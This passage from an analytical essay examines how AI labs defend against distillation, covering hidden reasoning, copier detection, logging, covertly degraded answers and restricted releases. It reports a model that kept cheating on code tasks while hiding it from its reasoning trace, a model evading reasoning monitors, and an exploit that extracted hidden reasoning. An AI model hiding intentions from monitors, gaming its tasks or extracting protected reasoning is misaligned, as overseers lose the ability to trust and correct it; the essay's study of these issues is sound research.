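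The problem is more serious with agents, which can do damage before anyone sees a final answer. Suppose a company tells an agent to delete old files, and it deletes a folder that somebody still needs. The action log shows the deletion, but the reasoning trace might also show that the agent noticed recent changes in the folder and decided to ignore them, or that it never looked. The company would fix those two faults differently. O’Shei argues that a trace is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so without it a bad process can run longer before anyone stops it.

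A summary of a model's reasoning may help, but it can also mislead. Hartman and colleagues note that a summary can leave out key steps or introduce claims that aren't in the original. Users can't check for this because they see only the summary, even though they pay for all of the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the typical summary for GPT-5.4 mini had about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the full reasoning.

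When a model's reasoning is hidden, customers can still inspect what an agent does, require its approval requests to go to a person, and ask it to record its reasons in ordinary text as it works. But a record written for a reader differs somewhat from the text the model uses to reach a decision, and it can more easily make a poor decision sound sensible.

### What outside researchers can no longer study

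A trace is useful for auditing only if it reflects what actually led to the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Taking a trace at face value is therefore risky, but people still need to study traces, because final answers alone could not have revealed this problem.

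Outsiders could do similar work at the time, because both models showed their reasoning. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, and looked for traces in which the model argued for "yes" both times. They tested Claude and Gemini as well as open models. A researcher who sees only a summary with no mention of the hint can't tell whether it was missing from the reasoning too.

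Researchers can study open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which show their full reasoning. But the results may not hold for the closed models that businesses and governments use, which are much stronger, differ in size and training, and may reason differently.

To test whether hiding Claude's and GPT's reasoning worked, Javaheri and colleagues needed the real traces for comparison. They got them by exploiting a security weakness, which they reported to the companies. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI have closed many such gaps, independent researchers will find it harder to check the companies' claims about how much protection hiding reasoning provides.

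Some evaluators get more access than the public. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, could see only summaries of o1's reasoning when it examined the model in 2024. The following year, OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to GPT-5's reasoning traces. This is a sensible compromise, because an evaluator working under contract poses little distillation risk. But the company chooses who gets access and can withdraw it, and a handful of evaluators can't investigate as many questions as the whole research community.

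### Whether monitoring inside the lab is enough

Labs can reasonably reply to these complaints that they can still read the hidden reasoning themselves, and that hiding it may even help keep it an accurate record of the model's thinking. In July 2025, more than 40 researchers from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute argued in "Chain of Thought Monitorability" that a model has to write out its reasoning to complete sufficiently hard tasks, which gives people a chance to catch it planning something harmful. They also warned that this opportunity is fragile, because a model trained to produce reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out the parts that look bad.

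An OpenAI experiment earlier that year had shown how this could happen. Researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and it often wrote plainly in its traces that it meant to. When they penalised the model for writing this, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. They recommended that developers avoid training reasoning this way, and suggested showing users a summary from a separate model if the raw text was unsuitable.

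If users can see the raw reasoning, a developer has a reason to tidy it up. R1's early traces mixed languages, so DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one, which made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. That change was mild, and R1's traces stayed informative. A company worried about its reputation might make larger changes after its model wrote something embarrassing about a customer.

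This is a good argument for keeping summaries, but it doesn't require a developer to withhold traces from everyone who asks. A developer can avoid training on its model's reasoning whether or not outsiders read it. Anthropic's 2025 offer of raw traces to selected customers showed that a company can publish summaries and still give fuller access to people who need it.

Internal monitoring also has limits. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could evade the company's reasoning monitors when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. These results are fairly reassuring, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing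 the unwelcome one. But customers who see only summaries can't repeat the test, so they depend on OpenAI to tell them if the next model gets better at evading the company's monitors.

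## Logging, identity checks and altered answers

Hiding a model's reasoning reduces what a copier gets from each request. Developers also try to identify copiers so they can block their requests, close their accounts or, as US agencies suggest, quietly give them worse answers. This requires records of who sent what, and most people in those records are ordinary customers.

### Telling a copier from a busy customer

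A provider can learn very little from a single request, but it can look at thousands of them together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*, an article in the payments trade press, argues that nobody can distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one, so a lab can fully solve the problem only by restricting who uses its model. The first claim is roughly true of a query viewed alone.

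Some evidence of copying is in the text of the requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Another copier told Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into various languages. Repetition alone doesn't prove copying, since an insurer that has a model read 50,000 claims also sends the same instruction 50,000 times. Repetition is more suspicious when the instruction asks for reasoning, or when the tasks cover exactly the skills a lab would want to train.

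Timing and payments can connect accounts that look separate. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February, accounts with shared payment methods sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, apparently to spread the load. Anthropic traced some of them to individual DeepSeek researchers through request metadata, the technical data sent with each request. It linked other accounts to Moonshot because their metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

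The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to compare each account's usage with its subscription, and to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. Few people work around the clock, so constant maximum use suggests that a team or a program is using the account. But it could also come from one programmer who leaves several agents running overnight.

Volume is a poor guide when a copier has enough accounts. These averages come from dividing the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI reported:

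| Campaign in 2026 | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

The OpenAI figure counts only requests that matched the extraction pattern, so those accounts may have sent more. But a limit low enough to stop six requests a day would make the product useless, so providers have to find the connections between accounts. Anthropic tries to attribute a whole network to one organisation before acting. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

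Distillation is hardest to recognise when the requests come from real users. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, so the prompts came from people doing ordinary work. One proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. In such cases the prompts may look innocent until someone tries to extract the model's reasoning, and the provider has to rely on where the requests came from.

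### The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI

The July campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models shows how quickly such a network can grow. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI dated the first low-level activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same extraction pattern. By 28 July there were 15,000 suspicious users, and OpenAI said it had fully disrupted the operation that day.

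The users were moving encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking the model to write it out in plain text. If all 16,000 prompts had worked, they would have yielded 16 times as many traces as the s1 study used. OpenAI banned the accounts, fixed the flaw, tightened its sign-up controls and expanded its network monitoring.

OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it was unclear whether all of it was related. Some of it may have come from other copiers, or from people who had learned the same trick. OpenAI published no evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

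Keeping the evidence secret makes sense, because a copier who learns which clue exposed it can remove that clue next time. But outsiders then cannot check the link to Moonshot. In February, Anthropic at least described the kinds of evidence it had used, including IP addresses, metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. OpenAI could close the accounts without knowing who ran them, so the missing evidence matters much more for anyone who wants to punish Moonshot than for OpenAI's own defences.

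### When most blocks are mistakes

Developers decide what to block using classifiers, programs that sort requests into suspicious and innocent ones. 许超 reports that Anthropic's classifier for extraction attempts has a false positive rate below 0.1%. In the usual sense of the term, this means it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent requests. The number of mistakes could still be large if there are many innocent requests.

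Suppose a provider receives ten million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts. Its classifier catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests. The 0.1% is the upper limit of what Anthropic reported, and the other numbers are assumptions.

- The classifier correctly blocks 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 requests.
- It wrongly blocks 0.001 × 9,999,000 = 9,999 requests, or about 10,000.

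Only about 9% of the blocked requests are extraction attempts. More generally, if a share $p$ of requests are attempts, the classifier catches a share $r$ of them, and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

The same classifier therefore does much better when copying is more common:

| Extraction attempts | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
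|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 requests | 950 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,500 | 9,990 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

Anthropic was probably not in the top row in the summer of 2026. Alibaba alone sent nearly 3 million requests on its busiest day, which would be one in 10,000 requests only if Claude had received 30 billion that day. But a provider that drives most copiers away moves up the table. Its classifier makes about as many mistakes as before but catches fewer copiers, so a larger share of its blocks fall on innocent people.

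Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted by a wrong block. If mistakes occur at random, an agent that sends 1,000 innocent requests during a job has a 63% chance of at least one wrong block. An unattended agent may then stop, whereas a person in a chat can rephrase the question.

Using two classifiers in sequence can reduce both false positives and compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system for harmful content in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. Anthropic's anti-distillation system also has two stages. In a hypothetical example, the first stage catches 98% of extraction attempts and flags 2% of innocent requests. The second confirms 97% of the attempts it receives and wrongly confirms 5% of the innocent requests. Together they catch about 95%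 of attempts with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the slower classifier processes only about 200,000 of the ten million requests.

Banning an account for many flagged requests is safer than banning it for one. An honest account with 1,000 requests would get one wrong flag on average, and if mistakes were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. In practice they aren't independent, because a developer whose standard instructions resemble an extraction attempt might trigger the classifier every time. That account would look just like a determined copier's, so someone has to read the requests before closing it.

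Anthropic tells customers that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken its usage policy, but it reserves the right to limit, suspend or end their access on suspicion. A business that depends on Claude therefore needs a quick way to appeal. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began extracting data. Acting this quickly limits how much a copier can collect but leaves little time to check for mistakes.

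### Checking who the customer is

A provider that knows who its customers are doesn't have to infer everything from their behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification, which requires a government-issued identity document from someone at the customer's organisation. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a copier who wants thousands of verified accounts needs thousands of documents. OpenAI said it introduced the policy because a small minority of developers broke its rules. But it also required verification to see reasoning summaries from some models, which fits a fear of copying better than a fear of dangerous answers.

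Anthropic checks identity more selectively. When it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity and ban accounts that don't provide it. Most customers avoid the check if the signs are reliable. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers most often exploited these routes. Students and independent researchers with little money are also likely to use them.

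Other rules exclude customers based on their location or ownership, regardless of how they use the models. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported regions in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to any company more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Its reasons included distillation and the risk that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the state. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

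An honest subsidiary in Singapore will probably obey the ownership rule, but a copier will try to hide its owner. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Alibaba's accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. MiniMax's shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax. The bans still have some value, because a provider that can show where a customer is or who owns it can close the account without proving that the customer was copying.

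The agencies say Chinese labs send some requests through cloud platforms and aggregators, services that offer many companies' models through one connection and automatically obscure details about the user. OpenAI or Anthropic can't ask these users for identity documents unless the intermediary cooperates.

### How long to keep records

A provider often learns what to look for only after a campaign has started. In OpenAI's case, 27 days passed between the first activity and the shutdown. On 28 July, a company that kept its records for 30 days could still have traced the campaign back to its start, while one that deleted them after a week would have seen nothing before 21 July.

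In 2025, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring logs for at most 30 days, according to its API documentation. Anthropic's policies let it keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. Long storage helps investigators link a new campaign to an old one, but a wrongly flagged customer's private material may stay on file long after an unflagged customer's has been deleted.

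Hospitals, banks and law firms often want a zero-retention contract, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and answers once it has replied. Such a contract would also suit someone trying to copy the model. OpenAI required customers to get approval for zero retention, and Anthropic kept its safety classifiers' results even for customers who had it. From those results alone, an investigator could see, for example, that an account had triggered the extraction classifier 400 times, but couldn't read the requests to check whether the classifier was right.

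A provider could reduce this conflict by keeping different records for different periods. For example, a short digital fingerprint could have identified Alibaba's fixed instruction without a copy of the documents or code that came with it. Payment details and connection times also reveal less about a customer's work than the text does. These records wouldn't help much with a new extraction method that nobody has fingerprinted yet, so storing some full text for a few weeks would still be useful.

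### Sharing warnings between labs

A copier can use several companies' models at once, as Zhipu did for its hacking challenges, so each company may see only part of the campaign. One network of accounts can also serve several labs, as Alibaba's did. If one company identifies such a network, its warning may save another company weeks of work.

In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* emphasises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats, and commercial copying wasn't the agreement's main focus. By 2026, however, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect distillation, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Decoder.

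OpenAI's July case shows why this is useful. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same flaw and shared information about the incident with groups including the Forum. A description of a flaw contains no customer data and helps every company whose models have the flaw. Lists of suspicious accounts are riskier to share, because one company's mistake could lock an innocent customer out of several services, and the customer might never learn why. A company that receives such a list should look for evidence in its own records before banning anyone. Antitrust law also makes rivals cautious about what they share.

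The agencies want cloud platforms and aggregators to take part as well. Anthropic makes a similar appeal, arguing that copiers will otherwise switch to the provider with the weakest defences.

### The price of turning copiers away

Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. It also sets tighter usage limits on accounts that repeatedly try to extract Claude's reasoning. When blocked requests were free, testing extraction techniques was cheap. One lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

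The charge alone probably won't stop a well-funded lab. At an invented price of 10 cents per request, those 12,000 attempts would cost $1,200, and a copier using a stolen credit card wouldn't pay it. In the base-rate example, honest customers would pay about $1,000 for wrongly blocked requests and copiers would pay $95. These sums are small, but a customer may reasonably resent paying for an answer that Anthropic refused to give by mistake. Refunding wrong blocks on appeal would remove most of the unfairness without making large-scale experiments free again.

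许 reports that Anthropic also turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens and called the lost revenue "meaningful". Anthropic added that the industry's incentives discourage companies from doing this, because defences are expensive and copiers are paying customers.

The loss may still be small for a company of Anthropic's size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion. At Sonnet's list price of $15 per million output tokens, Anthropic would have to turn away about 22 trillion output tokens to lose 1% of that revenue. Businesses paid much less per token on average, and at that price it would take hundreds of trillions.

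The figure in the headline is larger and covers every kind of violation. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic didn't predict how much of that business it would lose through stricter enforcement, but the figure suggests that thorough enforcement could lose it far more revenue than cutting off distillers alone. Anthropic could recover some of the loss by selling the freed computing capacity to other customers.

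### Subtly altered answers

The agencies' most contentious advice is that companies should "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gains less from them. A copier that is banned knows to switch accounts, but one that receives bad answers might train on them without noticing and waste its money.

Some alterations are fairly harmless. A provider can shorten an explanation, or choose between equally good words in a pattern that it could later detect in a student model. This kind of watermark doesn't change the meaning, though it is more useful for proving copying than for preventing it. Alterations become a problem when a provider deliberately inserts errors, or secretly gives someone a much worse answer than the one they paid for.

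Subtle changes may not do much to a serious copier, since the altered traces that Javaheri and colleagues tested did lasting damage only when they also made the teacher very inaccurate. A provider that alters answers only for suspects could accept that inaccuracy, but the changes would no longer be subtle. The agencies themselves say Chinese labs have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting countermeasures. A lab with such a system can compare the answers with those another account receives and discard the bad ones.

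A wrongly suspected customer has no such system. If a developer used a classifier as accurate as the one in the base-rate example to choose which answers to alter, it would alter the answers to about 10,000 innocent requests for every 950 extraction attempts. A small company might put a flawed calculation into a contract, or faulty code into its product, without suspecting the model's developer. A visible block is annoying, but the customer knows about it and can ask someone else.

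A developer would also find it difficult to promise honest answers while secretly altering the answers some users get. Customers couldn't tell whether an error was deliberate, so they would have reason to be suspicious of every wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes.

Anthropic has already had to make hidden safeguards visible in a related area. Willison (2026) recorded on his blog in June that Claude Fable 5 launched with invisible safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and produce very few false positives. It then called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and give API customers a reason. Willison thought Anthropic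 should stop refusing this category of requests altogether.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes another way to change answers during a conversation. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude away from helping. This is easier to defend than degrading answers to prevent distillation, because it is meant to prevent a harmful answer. Someone copying a model may ask for a harmless answer, and the only reason to degrade it is what they might do with it later.

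Researchers who measure models are especially likely to attract suspicion. They typically send thousands of questions in the same format, often from a new account and often with a request to reason step by step. Suppose a model would get 80% of the questions right, but the provider secretly replaces a tenth of its answers, spread evenly across the test, with wrong ones. The score drops to 72%, and the researcher unknowingly publishes a false result.

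The error is more serious in a safety test. Degraded answers about hacking or biology could make a dangerous model look less capable than it is, and the researcher might then understate the danger to others. A provider could exempt approved evaluators, but then independent researchers couldn't be sure that they were testing the same model as the approved evaluators.

Visible measures avoid most of these problems. A provider that suspects copying can refuse to answer, ask for identification, or openly switch to a weaker model. A copier then learns something about the defences, but a benchmark researcher also learns which answers to leave out.

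### What the same records reveal about misuse

Records collected to catch distillation can also expose much more harmful misuse. Anthropic's September report covers espionage, extortion, scams and biological misuse as well as distillation. In one case, the company's investigators followed a Russian-speaking operator, apparently connected to state espionage, who used AI to rebuild malware whenever security software detected it. They found that the operator's targets included more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. A single request to fix a piece of code might have looked ordinary on its own.

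Defences against distillation and against crime sometimes overlap. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to carry on conversations as thousands of invented people. Most of the accounts came from Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general measures against account abuse often shut such accounts down. A lab that improved its proxy detection only to protect its profits would therefore still hinder some criminals.

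The distillation investigations also show how much private material a provider can see. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their customers' requests, Anthropic received code and working passwords from Chinese companies, and login details for a Russian government database. It found one user, probably linked to the Chinese military, analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. It also received names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of Xiaomi's users. Many of these people did not know that Anthropic was involved.

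Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were responsible for sending the data, and Anthropic had good reason to investigate. But Anthropic's account is also a reminder that an investigator searching an AI company's logs for copied reasoning may come across a patient's diagnosis or a journalist's source. Limiting who can open these records, and recording who does, would reduce the risk to privacy without preventing investigations.

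People who test a model's defences face a different problem, because they have to do what an attacker does. In September 2024, soon after OpenAI released o1 with its reasoning hidden, users who asked about that reasoning reported getting emails that threatened to cut off their access. One of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran an AI bug-bounty programme at Mozilla and had been trying to jailbreak the model. The artist Reid Southen lost several Midjourney accounts while documenting how the company's image generator reproduced scenes from films. Southen's case had nothing to do with distillation, but it shows how a company can use account bans against someone whose findings embarrass it.

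In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" that companies promise not to sue people for good-faith safety research that follows rules for disclosing flaws. Companies would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers or a fair appeals process would decide who qualifies for this second protection. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. In a 2025 follow-up, "In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough," Longpre and colleagues also called for a way to report a flaw in one model to every developer it might affect.

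A copier could pose as a researcher, which Anthropic says already happens with accounts in its security research programme. Capping the number of requests would help, since a researcher can demonstrate a flaw with a few hundred, while a copier usually wants many thousands of answers. Researchers could also register their accounts and describe their tests beforehand, so that investigators would recognise the traffic.

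Developers have their own reasons to accept such an arrangement. In August 2026, outside researchers reported to OpenAI a flaw similar to the one in the July campaign. To find it, they had to extract reasoning that OpenAI meant to keep hidden, and their requests alone would have given a classifier little basis for distinguishing them from Moonshot.

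## Decisions about which models to release and to whom

Classifiers and account checks apply to people who can already query a model. A developer can also withhold a model from most people, which keeps those people from copying it. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this with some of their strongest systems in 2026. They mostly gave other reasons, so judging how much the fear of copying influenced them takes care.

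### A test for motives

Developers held models back before they worried about distillation. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. It released the largest last because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI wasn't selling access to any model then, so it had no customers to lose to a copy. A staged release alone is therefore not evidence that a developer fears being copied.

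According to innovation economics, if a developer restricts access to a model because it fears copying, the restriction should come soon after the developer discovers copying and mostly affect what copiers collect. The evidence for this motive is stronger if the developer also names copying as a reason. But a developer with this motive might not mention it, because preventing cyberattacks sounds better than protecting revenue.

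Timing is the weakest of these signs. Suppose a lab discovers copying campaigns at random, one every two months on average. The chance that it discovered at least one in the two months before any given launch is

$$1 - e^{-2/2} \approx 63\%$$

Anthropic measured distillation campaigns in every month from March to July 2026, so most launches would follow a campaign even if the two were unrelated. Timing therefore suggests a connection that year only if the gap between campaign and launch is very short or the restriction matches what the copiers were doing.

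### Why Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the same month it accused three Chinese labs of copying Claude. On 7 April it announced that only selected organisations would get the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In the system card, its published account of the model's testing, Anthropic explains that it restricted access because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It wanted defenders to use the model first. Anthropic also says in the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

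Anthropic had commercial reasons too. *Release tension* (2026), an article in The Economist, listed three:

- Nobody can distil a model that they can't query.
- Computing power was short, and Mythos Preview cost customers five times as much as Opus 4.6.
- Application makers such as Cursor can't build on a model they can't get, so their customers may move to Anthropic's own tools.

Anthropic's next release helps to separate these motives. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that pass requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos. A copier who wanted Mythos's programming or general reasoning could therefore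 get nearly all of it from Fable. A company that restricted Mythos mainly to prevent copying would have kept those abilities private too. The division remained in November, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos.

Concern about misuse explains the period from April to June less completely, because Anthropic was withholding harmless abilities along with dangerous ones. Anthropic says its safeguards weren't yet good enough to separate the two. Scarce computing power probably contributed. Fable launched at less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and even then Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity.

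Delay is also a poor defence against copying. Suppose a model is ready now and its developer releases it after $d$ months. A distiller needs $c$ months of access to make a comparable copy, and an independent rival will match the model $r$ months from now whatever happens. The developer's lead in public sales is

$$\min(c,\; r - d)$$

If $c$ is 4 and $r$ is 7, releasing the model at once gives a lead of four months, and waiting four months gives a lead of three. Waiting never lengthens the lead, because the distiller needs just as long to copy the model after a later release, and the independent rival keeps making progress during the wait. Waiting makes commercial sense only if the developer gains enough during that time from selected customers or from using the model internally.

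Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of the delay, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). He was answering a critic and had reason to stress the sacrifice, but the arithmetic supports his claim.

By September Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, probably largely because access was restricted. However, only one of the campaigns in the same report involved Fable, which was on public sale for part of the period, so some copiers may have preferred the cheaper Opus models. The lack of attempts also doesn't show why Anthropic restricted Mythos, since the restriction could have prevented copying without being designed to.

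For a few weeks the US government decided who could use two of Anthropic's models. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions that barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith 2026) reported that the government had cleared Mythos for some American companies. The government said it was worried that users could jailbreak the models, so this interruption isn't evidence of a fear of copying either.

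### Where copying is a stated reason

The restriction on distillation in the Fable launch passes every part of the test. Anthropic listed distillation beside hacking and biology as a subject that triggers a switch to Opus 4.8, and explained that copies could spread near-frontier abilities without safeguards. The Alibaba campaign it reported to Congress lasted until at least 5 June, four days before the launch. The flagged requests can be harmless in content, so fear of misuse by the person asking can't explain the restriction.

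This narrowed the release only slightly. A copier whose requests are switched to Opus 4.8 can still copy Opus 4.8, so the switch protects only the abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks. Accounts differ on how open Anthropic was about the switches. In the launch announcement, Anthropic promised to tell users about every switch, but the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that the first version told them in every case except distillation. The Stimson Center may have been referring to the invisible safeguards on building frontier models, for which Anthropic later apologised.

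Another launch condition could serve either purpose. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. A week earlier, CNAS had pointed out that Amazon's cloud business promises not to share customers' prompts and answers with model developers, which can keep developers from noticing that their models are being copied. The new rule might help Anthropic detect such copying, but Anthropic said the purpose was to catch new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms.

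OpenAI's restricted releases look much like the division between Fable and Mythos. A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI gave vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a hacking-focused version of a model already on general sale. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models rated that high. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days later without the abilities that led to the rating. In both cases OpenAI kept hacking skills out of its general releases but still sold the general abilities that most copiers want.

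Rivalry explains some decisions about individual customers better than fear of distillation does. *The Great Segmentation*, an investor's blog post, reports that OpenAI cut off Cursor's API access on 12 November after SpaceX bought Cursor, citing earlier breaches of contract. SpaceX owns xAI, and Musk had testified that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI could reasonably have worried that Cursor would pass its models' answers to xAI, but a competitor's purchase of Cursor might have been reason enough to cut off access.

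Labs could go further and keep their best models for their own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this would help them beat established software companies but probably destroy their API revenue. Anthropic has done a mild version of this. It limits direct use of Mythos to vetted customers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but it also uses the model's abilities in Claude Security, which is open to all its enterprise customers. Selling a finished security product limits misuse and copying, and gives Anthropic a feature that rival security companies can't freely buy.

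### Why companies publish weights anyway

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up control of copying. This makes sense if it earns its money from complementary assets.

The clearest example was Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't its business. Meta earned its money from advertising, so it lost few sales when others copied its Llama models. Outside developers also improved the tools that Meta used. Nvidia can give away models because they create demand for its chips. Cloud companies benefit similarly from other companies' open models. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which American labs accuse of copying.

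OpenAI does sell access to models, which makes its gpt-oss release harder to explain. Soon after DeepSeek published R1 in early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. OpenAI published two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger one roughly matched o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI already sold. Two days later OpenAI launched GPT-5, so gpt-oss gave competitors little that OpenAI still needed to protect.

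OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July for more safety tests, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's o3. Concern about misuse explains the delay, since a company that feared copying wouldn't have published the weights at all.

Releasing a weaker model can be a defence against distillation. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that a developer that can't reliably detect copying can distil its own model and offer the cheaper version, competing for customers that a copier would otherwise win. Users keep some of the benefits of competition. The strategy works only if the developer can bring the smaller model to market cheaply. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, did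 something similar when it distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight versions.

Meta has since moved the other way and kept the weights of its Muse models private. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source because of safety risks. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers that spring, and Meta was spending heavily on researchers and data centres, so it also had more reason to earn money from its models directly. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was training a new model partly on the outputs of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Meta was thus using other companies' open models to build one it planned to keep closed. Meta didn't give copying as its reason for keeping weights private, and the wish for revenue is a simpler explanation.

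### Who may train on the answers

A company can publish weights and still restrict what people do with the model's answers.

| Model | May others train on its answers? |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Only to improve Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes, but the name of any model they release must begin with "Llama" |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Yes, but a student trained to perform like Gemma falls under Gemma's terms |
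| DeepSeek R1 | Yes, and DeepSeek expressly permits distillation |
| gpt-oss | Yes |
| GPT and Claude through an API | Not to build competing models |

Meta relaxed its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models while it was still trying to make Llama a standard. Keeping the ban would have discouraged the developers Meta wanted to attract, and Meta would have struggled to prove where a student model's training data came from.

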